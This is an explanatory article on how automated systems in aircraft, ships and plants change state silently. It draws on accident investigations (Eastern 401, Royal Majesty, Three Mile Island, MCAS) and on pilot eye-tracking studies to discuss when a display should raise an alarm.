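# Silent state changes in automation: whether operators notice them and when a monitoring display should raise an alarm

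## What it means for automation to change state silently

Autopilots, ships' steering systems and process controllers change what they are doing many times a day. Some of these changes set off a bell or a flashing light. Many more are silent state changes, which alter only a word or a lamp on a status display, so the operator has to look at the right place at the right time to notice them. Most research on the problem concerns airliner flight decks, where one accident illustrates nearly every part of it.

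### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami with 176 people aboard. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms the nose gear is locked did not come on. They broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades to deal with the problem. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the sequence of what followed almost to the second.

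At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the lens assembly of the dead light and jammed it while putting it back. The captain sent the second officer down to a bay under the cockpit to look at the gear directly. At about that moment, 288 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered a slight downward lurch, and the aircraft began to sink at 200 feet per minute.

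According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the captain may have pressed on the control wheel as he turned to speak. A push of 15 pounds (20 with the other of the autopilot's two computers) cancelled altitude hold, so that a pilot could always override it. The autopilot stayed on but switched to holding the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose) and following light forces on the wheel. The engagement lever did not move and no disconnect warning appeared. A small light on the panel below the windscreen went out, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two annunciator panels.

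Someone corrected an initial 100-foot loss of altitude after about 30 seconds, during a turn that air traffic control had requested, but altitude hold stayed off. Engine power began to decrease in steps 160 seconds before impact. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots reduced it on purpose because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. If altitude hold had been on, the autopilot would have raised the nose to maintain altitude. Because it was off, the aircraft descended as power decreased.

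At 1,750 feet, 94 seconds before impact, a half-second chime signaled that the plane had deviated 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it. The alerting system also had a continuously flashing amber light, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not work below 2,500 feet. A training film of the accident shows the light flashing, and *Lockheed Model L-1011*, an account by the US aviation regulator (FAA), cautions that viewers may wrongly conclude that the crew missed two warnings. A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar, but he knew that such readings were sometimes false and asked only how things were coming along. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two more died later. The nose gear was down and locked, and both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

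The NTSB named the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. That finding is fair but incomplete. The altimeters and vertical speed indicators were in view and showed the descent, but the NTSB also recommended in *Safety Recommendations A-73-11 thru 13* (1973) that the amber light flash at every altitude.

### States, modes and signals

A system's state is what it is doing or is set to do at a given moment, including its mode, inputs, permissions and health. A mode is a state in which the automation follows a particular set of rules, so the same input or situation has a different effect in another mode. Pulling back the throttles of the L-1011 airliner slowed it in one mode and made it descend in another.

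Annunciation means showing the current state on a display without trying to draw attention to it. The letters "ALT" were an example. An alarm is meant to draw attention and prompt a timely response. The chime was a weak alarm. Aviation documents usually call an alarm an "alert". The operator is whoever is responsible for supervising the system, whether a pilot, a ship's officer or a control room worker.

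Modern airliners have a flight mode annunciator, a strip on the pilot's main display that names the active and armed modes of the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. An armed mode takes over when a certain condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the radio beam that leads down to the runway. In a diagram published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), pilots learn of modes from lamps on the control panel and from green or white text on the main display. When the autopilot switches from climbing to holding an altitude, one word on the strip changes.

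Between a changed word and a siren there are several steps, and a designer can put any given change on any of them.

| Signal | What reaches the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No display changes | An autopilot drops a mode and its name stays on the panel |
| Changed text | A word or lamp differs from before | "ALT" disappears from the annunciator |
| Brief highlight | The new text stands out for some seconds, then looks like the rest | A box appears round a new mode name |
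| Visual alarm | A light or message that draws the eye and persists | The flashing amber altitude light |
| Sound or touch | A signal that reaches someone looking elsewhere | The altitude chime; a control column that shakes before a stall |
| Required acknowledgement | A signal that continues until the operator responds | An autopilot disconnect horn that a pilot must cancel |
| Automatic stop | The system halts or refuses to go on | A train that brakes when its driver does not respond |

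Changes at the top three steps are silent. It is less clear that a highlight counts as silent, but it expires whether or not anyone has seen it, and nobody has to respond to it. The last step has no close equivalent in an aircraft, which cannot stop in the air.

The example of "nothing" comes from the same L-1011. Its two autopilot computers had mismatched settings. If one of them was in charge, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have cancelled altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed "ALT". The NTSB thought the other computer was in charge that night and that the mismatch played no part. It is still the worst arrangement in the table, because a first officer who checked the panel would have been misinformed.

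The steps are ordered by how much attention each signal demands, not by how well it works. Nobody noticed the half-second chime, even though a chime ranks above a persistent light. The chime also came late, because it was triggered by the consequence of the mode change and the change itself had no alarm. If the NTSB's reconstruction is right, an alarm on the loss of altitude hold would have sounded 194 seconds before the chime.

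### Why designers choose silence

Flight deck designers have good reasons not to make a noise for every mode change. They follow a principle called the dark or quiet cockpit. A Boeing 737 pilot interviewed by the management magazine Planet Lean explains that warning lights stay off while everything works, so a light that comes on shows the crew immediately which system is affected. The US Department of Transportation (2013) likewise states, in a collection of design guidance for flight decks, that conditions which do not require the crew's awareness should not generate an alert.

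Most mode changes fit that description. The pilot has just asked for them, or they are the next stage of a plan that the pilot entered before departure, and they call for no action. They also arrive in clusters, above all on final approach, when several can happen in a short time and the crew has most to do. An alarm on each would mostly tell pilots what they already knew, and would do it while they were busy. Eastern's disabled amber light was probably a product of this thinking. An aircraft below 2,500 feet is usually on its way to land and leaves its selected altitude on purpose, so the light would have flashed on ordinary approaches. (The NTSB does not record the reason.)

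A quiet cockpit lights up for faults, so it can miss a change that is normal for the machine but dangerous in the circumstances. On Flight 401, the investigators found no fault in any system before impact apart from the two bulbs. The autopilot behaved correctly when it gave up altitude hold in response to a push on the wheel, so a rule that checks only for faulty components would not have flagged that dangerous change.

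The psychologist Donald Norman similarly argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that automation causes accidents through inadequate feedback to the people around it, rather than through its mere presence. Norman's view and the case for a quiet cockpit both accept that operators need some information but not all of it. They differ on how much information an operator needs while the system is working normally.

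### From controlling to supervising

What a silent state change means depends on how automation has changed the operator's job. A pilot flying by hand knows what the controls are doing because he or she is moving them. With the automation on, the pilot chooses a mode, enters targets and watches, which researchers call supervisory control. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) noted that the workload in supervisory control swings from "light and boring" in routine periods to extremely demanding when action is critical.

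A supervisor needs to know the current mode to predict what the next input will do and what the system will do if left alone. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied both in airliners whose flight management system can fly a programmed route from takeoff through landing. They counted at least five ways a pilot could have the automation change altitude, each with its own rules. They also observed that these aircraft had lost some of the older cues, such as visibly moving throttle levers, from which pilots could infer what the automation was doing. More automation can therefore mean more to monitor. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, made the same point when they linked monitoring failures to accidents and major upsets.

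As Sarter and Woods describe it, pilots meet this demand by working out when a change is due and checking the annunciator then, rather than watching it constantly through the long parts of a flight when little changes. Eye-tracking studies have since tested how often pilots do look. Checking only when a change is due saves attention, but it covers only the changes that a pilot can foresee. The origin of a change therefore matters as much as how the display shows it.

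Operators command some changes themselves. When a pilot presses a button and the new mode name appears, the lack of an alert does little harm because the pilot is already paying attention. But the expected change can fail to happen. Sarter and Woods saw pilots enter a new target without activating any mode that would act on it, and then wonder why the aircraft did not respond.

Other changes are automatic and expected. When a climbing aircraft reaches the altitude the pilot selected, the autopilot levels off. The pilot set this up and knows roughly when to look.

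The remaining changes are automatic and unexpected. The system may switch modes by itself to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition, or an input made for one purpose may change the mode as a side effect. The loss of altitude hold on Flight 401 was one of these changes, even though a pilot probably caused it by hand, because nobody meant to command anything. The 1990 crash at Bangalore involved another. In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The entry would ordinarily have been routine, but within that band the automation was already in an altitude acquisition mode. The entry activated open descent, a mode in which the engines went to idle and the aircraft kept up its speed by descending steeply, and the crew didn't find out until ten seconds before impact.

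Whether a change is expected depends on the operator as well as the machine. Sarter and Woods tested twenty airline pilots in a simulator, and only five knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, was available. For the other fifteen, a routine, designed change was in effect unexpected. When there are two pilots, one may not expect a change that the other commands. In the cockpit of Flight 401, two lights that should have been lit were dark. The crew noticed the missing gear light at once because they had just moved the gear lever and were waiting for the light, whereas nobody was expecting any signal from the altitude light.

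### What Sarter and Woods added to the idea of mode error

Psychologists used the term "mode error" for part of this problem before anyone applied it to airliners. In the older sense, a mode error is carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. According to Norman, a designer can produce such errors by letting something be done one way in one mode and a different way in another. The standard examples were word processors, which changed modes only when the user did something, and the user had to act to make a mode error.

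Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (1995; manuscript in their 1993 report) that this account no longer covered the trouble people were having. Automation now changed modes in response to its surroundings, without a direct instruction, and could run for a long time before a wrong setting showed in the aircraft's behaviour. An operator could therefore get into trouble by failing to intervene, and Sarter and Woods added this error of omission to the older error of commission. Preventing it takes what they called mode awareness, a supervisor's ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

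The crew of Flight 401 made both kinds of error. Reducing power as though altitude hold were on was a mode error of the old sort, and failing to correct the descent was an omission. The accident does not fit well with Sarter and Woods's history, in which early automation had few modes and people caught their mistakes fairly quickly. With a dark night and a distracted crew, a 1972 autopilot was enough to produce the newer kind of failure, and later systems created many more opportunities for it.

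The best evidence for their claim is the simulator study with the twenty pilots. During an aborted takeoff, when the pilot has to take manual control of thrust, 65% of the pilots were unaware that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, and so did not disconnect the autothrottle. Some of them could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, which suggests that they had the knowledge but could not apply it in time. Four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of the four said he was following the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. When the simulator removed the radio signal that guides the final descent, about half did not know how this would affect the automation, and many had difficulty detecting the loss.

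The researchers tested only twenty pilots, on a flight designed to provoke these problems, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often they occur on an ordinary day. The study does establish that trained airline pilots can lose track of the mode while it is displayed in front of them. Sarter and Woods traced this to pilots' mistaken ideas of how the modes work and to displays that give raw indications the pilot must interpret. Their data cannot fully separate the two causes. A pilot who misses a change may never have looked at the annunciator, or may have read the new word without understanding what it meant for the next minute of flight.

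## Finding the changes that a system makes without telling anyone

Someone must list the changes a system can make before anyone can judge whether operators will notice them or whether they need an alarm. Designers do not always know all of these changes. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes how a team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system and found hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect and unintended side effects. A full airliner is harder to analyse because it has roughly 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control.

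### Building the inventory

An inventory of changes is a table with one row for each way a state can end. It starts from a list of states, which should cover inputs, permissions and health as well as named modes. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe list four things a pilot should know about any mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it will do when it reaches a target or fails to. They wrote these four points for training, but designers can use them too, because each one covers something that can change. For example, a data source can drop out, or a new target can replace the old one.

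Each row then needs the cause of the change, which is usually a deliberate command, an input meant for something else, a condition the system was waiting for, a lost signal, a protective limit or a fault. The next column records whether the operator, a colleague, the automation or nobody commands the change. The remaining columns record how the change is shown, how soon harm could follow if nobody responds, and whether the operator can undo it.

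The column on how a change is shown takes the most care, because a manual describes what the designer meant the display to do, which may not be what it does. It is safer to put the system or a simulator into the state and look at it from the operator's seat, then trace the wire or data field behind each indication to find out what drives it.

The table also needs rows for changes that should happen but don't. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. Part of the likely explanation is that the autopilot stayed in heading mode and never switched to navigation mode, so no word on the panel changed, and the pilots did not recognise the failure.

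Engineers already do something similar in a failure modes and effects analysis, where they work out what would happen if each part of a system failed. The inventory also has to cover changes that happen without any failure, such as the loss of altitude hold on Eastern 401.

### The Royal Majesty: falling back to poorer data

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening, in calm seas with ten miles of visibility, it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, an error that the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces to a problem with a cable.

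The autopilot followed a programmed track and took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. About an hour out of port, the cable to the receiver's antenna came apart at its connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do, and estimated the position from the compass heading and the ship's speed since the last good fix. The estimate did not account for the wind and current that were pushing the ship sideways.

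The receiver signalled this change in four ways. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen three inches high. It also marked its outgoing data as invalid and closed an electronic switch intended for an external alarm. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, where the officer on watch probably could not hear the chirp. The installer had not connected an alarm to the switch, and the autopilot did not check whether the data was marked invalid.

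Two manufacturers had made different assumptions about that mark. Raytheon, which built the receiver, labelled the output as GPS data in either mode and relied on other equipment to check the mark. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send empty fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning. So the console kept showing the ship on its intended track, and nothing visible on it changed.

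One loud alarm remained. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had parted, both positions were dead-reckoned from the same compass and speed log, so nothing triggered the alarm.

The officers had learned to trust that alarm because it usually sounded when the GPS signal broke up, as it sometimes had for a few minutes on earlier voyages. The NTSB thought this might have led to what the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry called a primary/backup inversion, in which people rely on the backup warning and stop reading the primary indication. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen "SOL" and "DR" before the grounding, although they knew what the letters meant and read coordinates from the same small screen every hour to plot on the chart.

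Plotting by hand copied the same wrong position, so it could not serve as an independent check. A second receiver, which used land-based Loran-C radio stations, showed the correct position at the grounding site. An automatic logger on the rear wall of the bridge had recorded a speed of exactly 12.7 knots and a course that flipped between 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was heading 336. According to the NTSB, the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, about the length of the whole voyage, but by the logger's times the satellite position was lost for good about 33 hours before the grounding.

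The officers on the last two watches had other chances to notice the error. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but the echo probably came from a different buoy far to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. When lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with their training and the design of the bridge.

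An inventory of that bridge would have included these rows. The times to harm are rough judgements; the other entries follow the investigation.

| Change of state | What causes it | Who commands it | How it is shown | How soon harm could follow | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver goes from satellites to dead reckoning | Lost antenna signal | The receiver, automatically | One-second chirp and small letters in the chart room; nothing at the console | Hours in open sea, much less near shoals | Yes: repair the cable or select Loran-C |
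| GPS position becomes erratic | Interference or a blocked view of the satellites | Nobody | The radar map jumps; a loud alarm sounds if two position estimates disagree | Minutes near land | Yes: steer a fixed course until the signal recovers |
| Autopilot goes from GPS to its own position estimate | The receiver stops sending or sends empty fields | The autopilot, automatically | Highlighted on all navigation and radar displays | Hours in open sea | Yes: restore the signal |
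| Ship leaves its track by more than 200 metres | Wind, current or steering error | Nobody | Loud alarm and message, calculated from the GPS position | Minutes near shoals | Yes, until the ship grounds |
| Depth alarm goes from 3 metres to zero | Crew turn it down in port and do not restore it | The crew | No alarm in shallow water | The next shoal | Yes: reset it |

Two of the alarms in the table need an accurate GPS position, so a single loose cable silently disabled both. Anyone who traced each alarm back to its data would have found this. The receiver's fallback, which was supposed to make it more useful, concealed the failure. The table shows that if the receiver had stopped transmitting instead, the autopilot would have highlighted the change on every navigation and radar display.

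The depth alarm involved a more ordinary kind of silent change. The officers said they normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but set it to zero in port so that it would not sound constantly. Investigators found it set to zero. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

Such a table is easy to fill in after an accident. STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, learned during the ship's construction that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but nobody told the company that the receiver would default to dead reckoning. An inventory based on the company's own documents would therefore have missed the most important entry, the switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would probably have exposed the weakness. It wanted the analysis repeated once all the connected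 equipment was final, because installations differ from ship to ship.

### Displays that show the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had shut. The presidential commission on the accident explained that the light showed the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's actual position. It went out because the signal holding the valve open had ended.

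Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve in the same line, and the loss of coolant partially melted the core. High temperatures in the discharge pipe were a sign of the leak, but the first valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings.

In an inventory, a valve like this needs one row for the command and another for the result. If a single lamp indicates both, it will be wrong when the valve jams, which is when the operator most needs it. The Royal Majesty's console had a similar flaw, because it displayed a calculated position the same way whether or not a satellite had confirmed it.

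### Modes that nobody asked for

Pilots regularly report modes that they did not mean to select. Rosenkrans quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer knocked the autopilot from altitude hold into climb while cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe. Light turbulence hid the slow climb, and the crew noticed only when the aircraft was 250 feet too high and the altitude alarm sounded. In another report, a Boeing 737 hit the wake of the aircraft ahead, and its autopilot switched from following the selected heading to control wheel steering mode. The aircraft turned about 70 degrees off course, and the crew learned of it from air traffic control.

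Asiana Airlines flight 214 got into a similar situation through a series of deliberate actions. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft towards the altitude entered on the control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, which the aircraft would climb to if the pilots abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the autothrottle added power to climb.

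The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The flight mode annunciator displayed "HOLD". The plane slowed from its target of 137 knots to about 103, and its tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The NTSB included the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" in the probable cause.

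A faulty radio altimeter triggered the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009, which killed nine people. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the altimeter showed a height of minus eight feet while the Boeing 737 was at almost 2,000 feet. The autothrottle closed the throttles as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The crew was trying to slow down and descend, so idle power looked normal at first. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path until the aircraft was close to stalling.

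In both accidents the annunciator showed the new mode name, so an inventory row containing only "shown on the annunciator" would not reveal a problem. The row also needs to include what could put the aircraft into that mode and whether the same indication appears when it is harmless.

### Faults that the automation absorbs

Some silent changes happen gradually. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its right outer engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, but it had no control over the rudder, which a pilot would normally use to counter uneven thrust. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further and further to the left.

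The captain was watching the airspeed when the autopilot ran out of wheel travel and the aircraft began to roll. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled over and dived more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Two people were seriously injured. The crew had known about the engine problem from the beginning. They didn't notice how much the autopilot was correcting for it, which masked its effect, although the tilted control wheel was in front of them.

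A system can reach this point without a failure. Rosenkrans cites the NTSB's account of a DC-10 that stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. The captain may have pulled a speed knob while setting it. That would have changed the autothrottle's mode and made the autopilot revert from holding speed to holding a rate of climb. The autopilot then kept raising the nose to maintain that rate at an altitude where the engines could not sustain it.

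To cover such cases, the inventory must include the remaining margin as a state, recording values such as the fraction of the autopilot's control travel in use. Rosenkrans reports that FAA guidance suggests a sound when the autopilot holds a sustained roll or pitch command to compensate for an unusual condition, or comes near its limits. Specialists call this "bark before bite". The FAA's examples of unusual conditions are ice on the airframe, unbalanced fuel and uneven thrust. China Airlines 006 had uneven thrust.

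### Functions that act with no indication

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system, or MCAS. If a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could act for about ten seconds, pause for five and repeat for as long as the reading stayed high. It used one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

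No annunciator showed that MCAS was active. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not describe it by name and their training did not cover it. An alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

Pilots could see the effect of MCAS because the trim wheels beside their seats turn whenever the tail is trimmed. But another automatic function turns the same wheels in ordinary flight, so pilots could not identify the cause from the movement. The inventory's entry for MCAS under "how it is shown" would have read "trim wheels turn, as they do at other times".

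### Finding two behaviours behind one display

That last entry is an example of a general pattern, and there is a method for looking for it. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) demonstrate the method on a car's cruise control, starting with something that happened to Degani.

A driver on a highway on a rainy night set his cruise control to match the traffic, which was moving at about 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill to a curve and a busy intersection, and he took his foot off the pedal to let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over and drove the car forward. He lost control as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

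The analysis begins with a diagram of every state of the machine and every event that moves it from one state to another. For a car's cruise control, Andre and Degani found five combinations of what the machine was doing and what the driver was doing. They then listed what the driver could tell from the controls and displays in each combination. The cruise control had an on/off switch but no display.

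| State | What the cruise control is doing | Switch | What happens if the driver's foot comes off the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Off | The car slows down |
| On | No speed set yet | On | The car slows down |
| Speed stored | 40 mph is in memory after the driver braked | On | The car slows down |
| Overridden | Engaged at 40 mph while the driver presses the gas | On | The car slows to 40 mph, then the machine takes over |
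| Active | Holding 40 mph | On | The foot is already off |

The final step is to compare the rows that look alike. In both "on" and "overridden", the switch is in the same position and the driver is controlling the speed with the pedal, but the car behaves differently when the driver lifts off. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver with perfect knowledge of the system could not tell from the controls which behavior to expect. The takeover at 40 is the only change that happens without the driver doing something at that moment.

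Two states can safely share a display if they respond the same way to everything that might happen next. The cruise control states "on" and "speed stored" both let the car slow down, so the difference does not matter to a driver on an exit ramp unless he presses the resume button, which makes the stored speed take effect. A lamp reading "engaged at 40" would distinguish the dangerous pair.

The method strictly requires that the operator not have to remember anything. Degani could have worked out the state if he had remembered pressing the button ten miles earlier. Designers often expect people to remember such things, which may be reasonable for a few seconds. The requirement is useful because it shows exactly where a design depends on memory. Someone can then ask how long the operator would have to remember and what else would be happening.

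The same comparison reveals the problem with the Royal Majesty's console, which looked the same with or without a satellite signal, and with the lamp at Three Mile Island. It does not reveal the problem on Asiana 214, because the mode had its own label, "HOLD".

One person can make the drawing for a cruise control by hand. An autopilot has far too many combinations for that, so the team that Rosenkrans describes used model checking and theorem proving, in which software examines every possible combination of modes and inputs in a formal model. The results depend on what the model includes. A model of the Royal Majesty's autopilot that took "GPS position" as a given input would have passed, because the problem lay in a cable and in another company's receiver.

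### Strong, silent and wrong

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who also studied mode awareness with Sarter, argued in 2024 that accidents like these belong in the same category. They start from a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the situation represented in its program and data, but cannot check whether that is its actual situation. MCAS did what was correct for an aircraft with its nose too high, but the real aircraft was flying normally.

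Dekker and Woods call automation "strong" if it has the authority to act on its own, and "silent" if people cannot readily see what it is doing or will do next. They add that it is often difficult to direct, in that the operator has no quick way to make it do something else. Since no designer can rule out every mismatch between the automation and the world, they want analysts to treat strong, silent and wrong behaviour as a top-level failure in every risk analysis. They also object to defining the system narrowly as its control software. On the 737 MAX, this definition allowed people to claim that the automation had not failed, because the sensor was not counted as part of it. Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents.

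Barshi concludes from their paper that if designers make automation strong and cannot prevent it from being wrong, they should at least keep it from being silent. He asks for clear indications of the current state, coming transitions, and any transition whose conditions are not met. The cases in this section support him to different degrees.

The Royal Majesty is the clearest case for an alarm. The officers knew what "DR" meant, they had more than a day to act, and switching to the other receiver would have solved the problem. The NTSB concluded that an alarm they had to silence would have alerted them shortly after they left Bermuda. China Airlines 006 is nearly as clear, because a sound as the autopilot approached its limit would have drawn the captain's attention to the control wheel while he could still correct the roll with the rudder.

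At Three Mile Island, a light driven by the valve's real position would probably have helped more than another alarm. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators had also been trained to worry about overfilling the cooling system, so they cut back the emergency water when the reactor needed it. An accurate light would have corrected their belief that the valve was closed, and might have led them to question whether the system was overfilling.

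An alarm for HOLD would have been of little use on Asiana 214. The autothrottle enters HOLD during many ordinary descents in flight level change, so pilots would hear the alarm often and soon discount it. The aircraft's low-speed warning sounded about ten seconds before impact, and an earlier warning of low speed near the ground might have saved the aircraft. The pilot expected the autothrottle to control the speed and did not know that it doesn't do so in HOLD. The NTSB listed the system's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, as contributing to the accident.

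Gaps in pilots' understanding of automation are common. Mauro and colleagues analysed written explanations from 178 airline pilots of why a correctly working autopilot had done something unexpected. When the aircraft overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. That fell to 49% when the autopilot was already levelling off and did not respond as expected to a new altitude, and to 21% when the aircraft missed height limits on a programmed descent. Neither flight hours nor years of experience predicted who would do well. Some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft these pilots flew, which could have lowered their results, but that alone is unlikely to explain the steep drop from simple functions to complex ones.

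MCAS is the strongest counterexample to the idea that announcing a change is enough. The Lion Air pilots already had many warnings, including a control column that shook for most of the flight, and a lamp marked "MCAS" would have meant nothing to them because they had never heard of it. Yet the day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and stopped it by switching off the electric trim, without knowing what was moving the tail. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and they used the same switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, so they turned the electric trim back on and MCAS acted again. They could not undo the change, which is why the inventory has a column for whether operators can.

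An alarm can make up for a silent change only if the operator understands the change and has the time and means to respond. If the display already names the mode but operators still cannot predict what it will do, training may help, but removing the mode may be better. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a new flight guidance system with seven modes in total and labels, such as "CLIMB", that describe what the aircraft is doing.

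## Measuring whether operators see a change on the display

An inventory may record that a change "appears on the annunciator", but an operator still has to look at it. Sarter and Woods could not tell how many of their pilots had never looked at the mode name and how many had looked at it without understanding it. Eye trackers can help distinguish these two cases.

An eye tracker records where a person looks. Researchers divide the flight deck into areas, such as the airspeed scale or the flight mode annunciator, and add up the time a pilot's eyes spend on each. Mumaw and colleagues collected these figures from studies of airline pilots in realistic simulators. While the autopilot flew an approach, pilots spent between 2% and 5% of the time looking at the annunciator. Boeing 747-400 pilots in one study spent 2% of the time on the annunciator and 14% on the attitude display, which shows whether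 the aircraft is pitching or banking.

Two percent is little more than a second per minute, but a mode name takes well under a second to read, so a pilot could look that briefly and still check every change. Total looking time is also a poor guide to performance. Among 20 Airbus A320 pilots who flew an approach by hand, the four who flew it best spent more time than the others looking at the attitude display. But among ten Boeing 737 pilots who flew a difficult approach on autopilot, those who spent more time looking at that display tended to perform worse.

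To find out whether pilots notice a change, researchers have to record when it happens and check where the pilots look in the next few seconds. Mumaw and colleagues found only two studies of airline pilots that did this for mode changes.

### Twenty pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator

A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, including Mumaw and Sarter, ran the first of these studies. Mumaw (2000) described the design in *What's it doing now?*, before the team had analysed the results. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion. All twenty flew only the 747-400 in their jobs. They used real airline checklists and procedures, and received air traffic control instructions from another location. The second pilot served as an experimenter, so the study measured individual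 pilots, not crews.

The team wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan the displays badly or because they do not know what to expect from the automation. It planned a flight that would force mode changes. Air traffic control changed the runway, altered an altitude restriction after departure and turned the aircraft off its programmed route. The pilot had to recover the modes that these instructions cancelled. At three points the team also displayed a false mode name on the annunciator, twice for the vertical mode and once for the autothrottle. After landing, the pilots took a test of how they thought the automation worked.

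On the 747-400, a green box surrounds a new mode name for ten seconds. The researchers checked whether the pilot looked at the name within those ten seconds and within twenty. Even after twenty seconds, pilots had not looked at the new name for 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of the automatic changes that the aircraft's behaviour gave them reason to expect, and 40% of the less expected automatic changes. So for at least roughly a third of all changes, the box disappeared before the pilot looked at the name.

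The difference between 31% and 40% is in the direction one would expect, but with so few pilots it may be due to chance. The 34% for changes that pilots commanded is more surprising, because one would expect people to see the result of a button they have just pressed. On this aircraft the buttons are on a panel below the windscreen and the mode names are on the main display, a separation Mumaw listed among his concerns. A pilot can press the button, assume the mode has changed and look elsewhere. This is harmless unless the system ignores the command or enters a different mode, in which case the pilot has no reason to suspect a problem.

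The study used three false mode names to test whether pilots who looked at them would recognize the error. Each name was wrong for that part of the flight and stayed on the display for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the first, ten at the second and ten at the third. In those 31 cases, one pilot said the mode was wrong.

Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either looked at the name without taking it in, or read it but did not know enough about the modes to see that it was out of place. Some pilots may also have noticed but said nothing, perhaps because the aircraft was otherwise flying as it should. The sample is too small for a precise rate. If the 31 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 17%, but they were not independent, since the same pilots account for several of them. Even the top of that range is far below what a designer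 would hope for from people looking directly at the error.

### Looking at VNAV ALT and doing nothing

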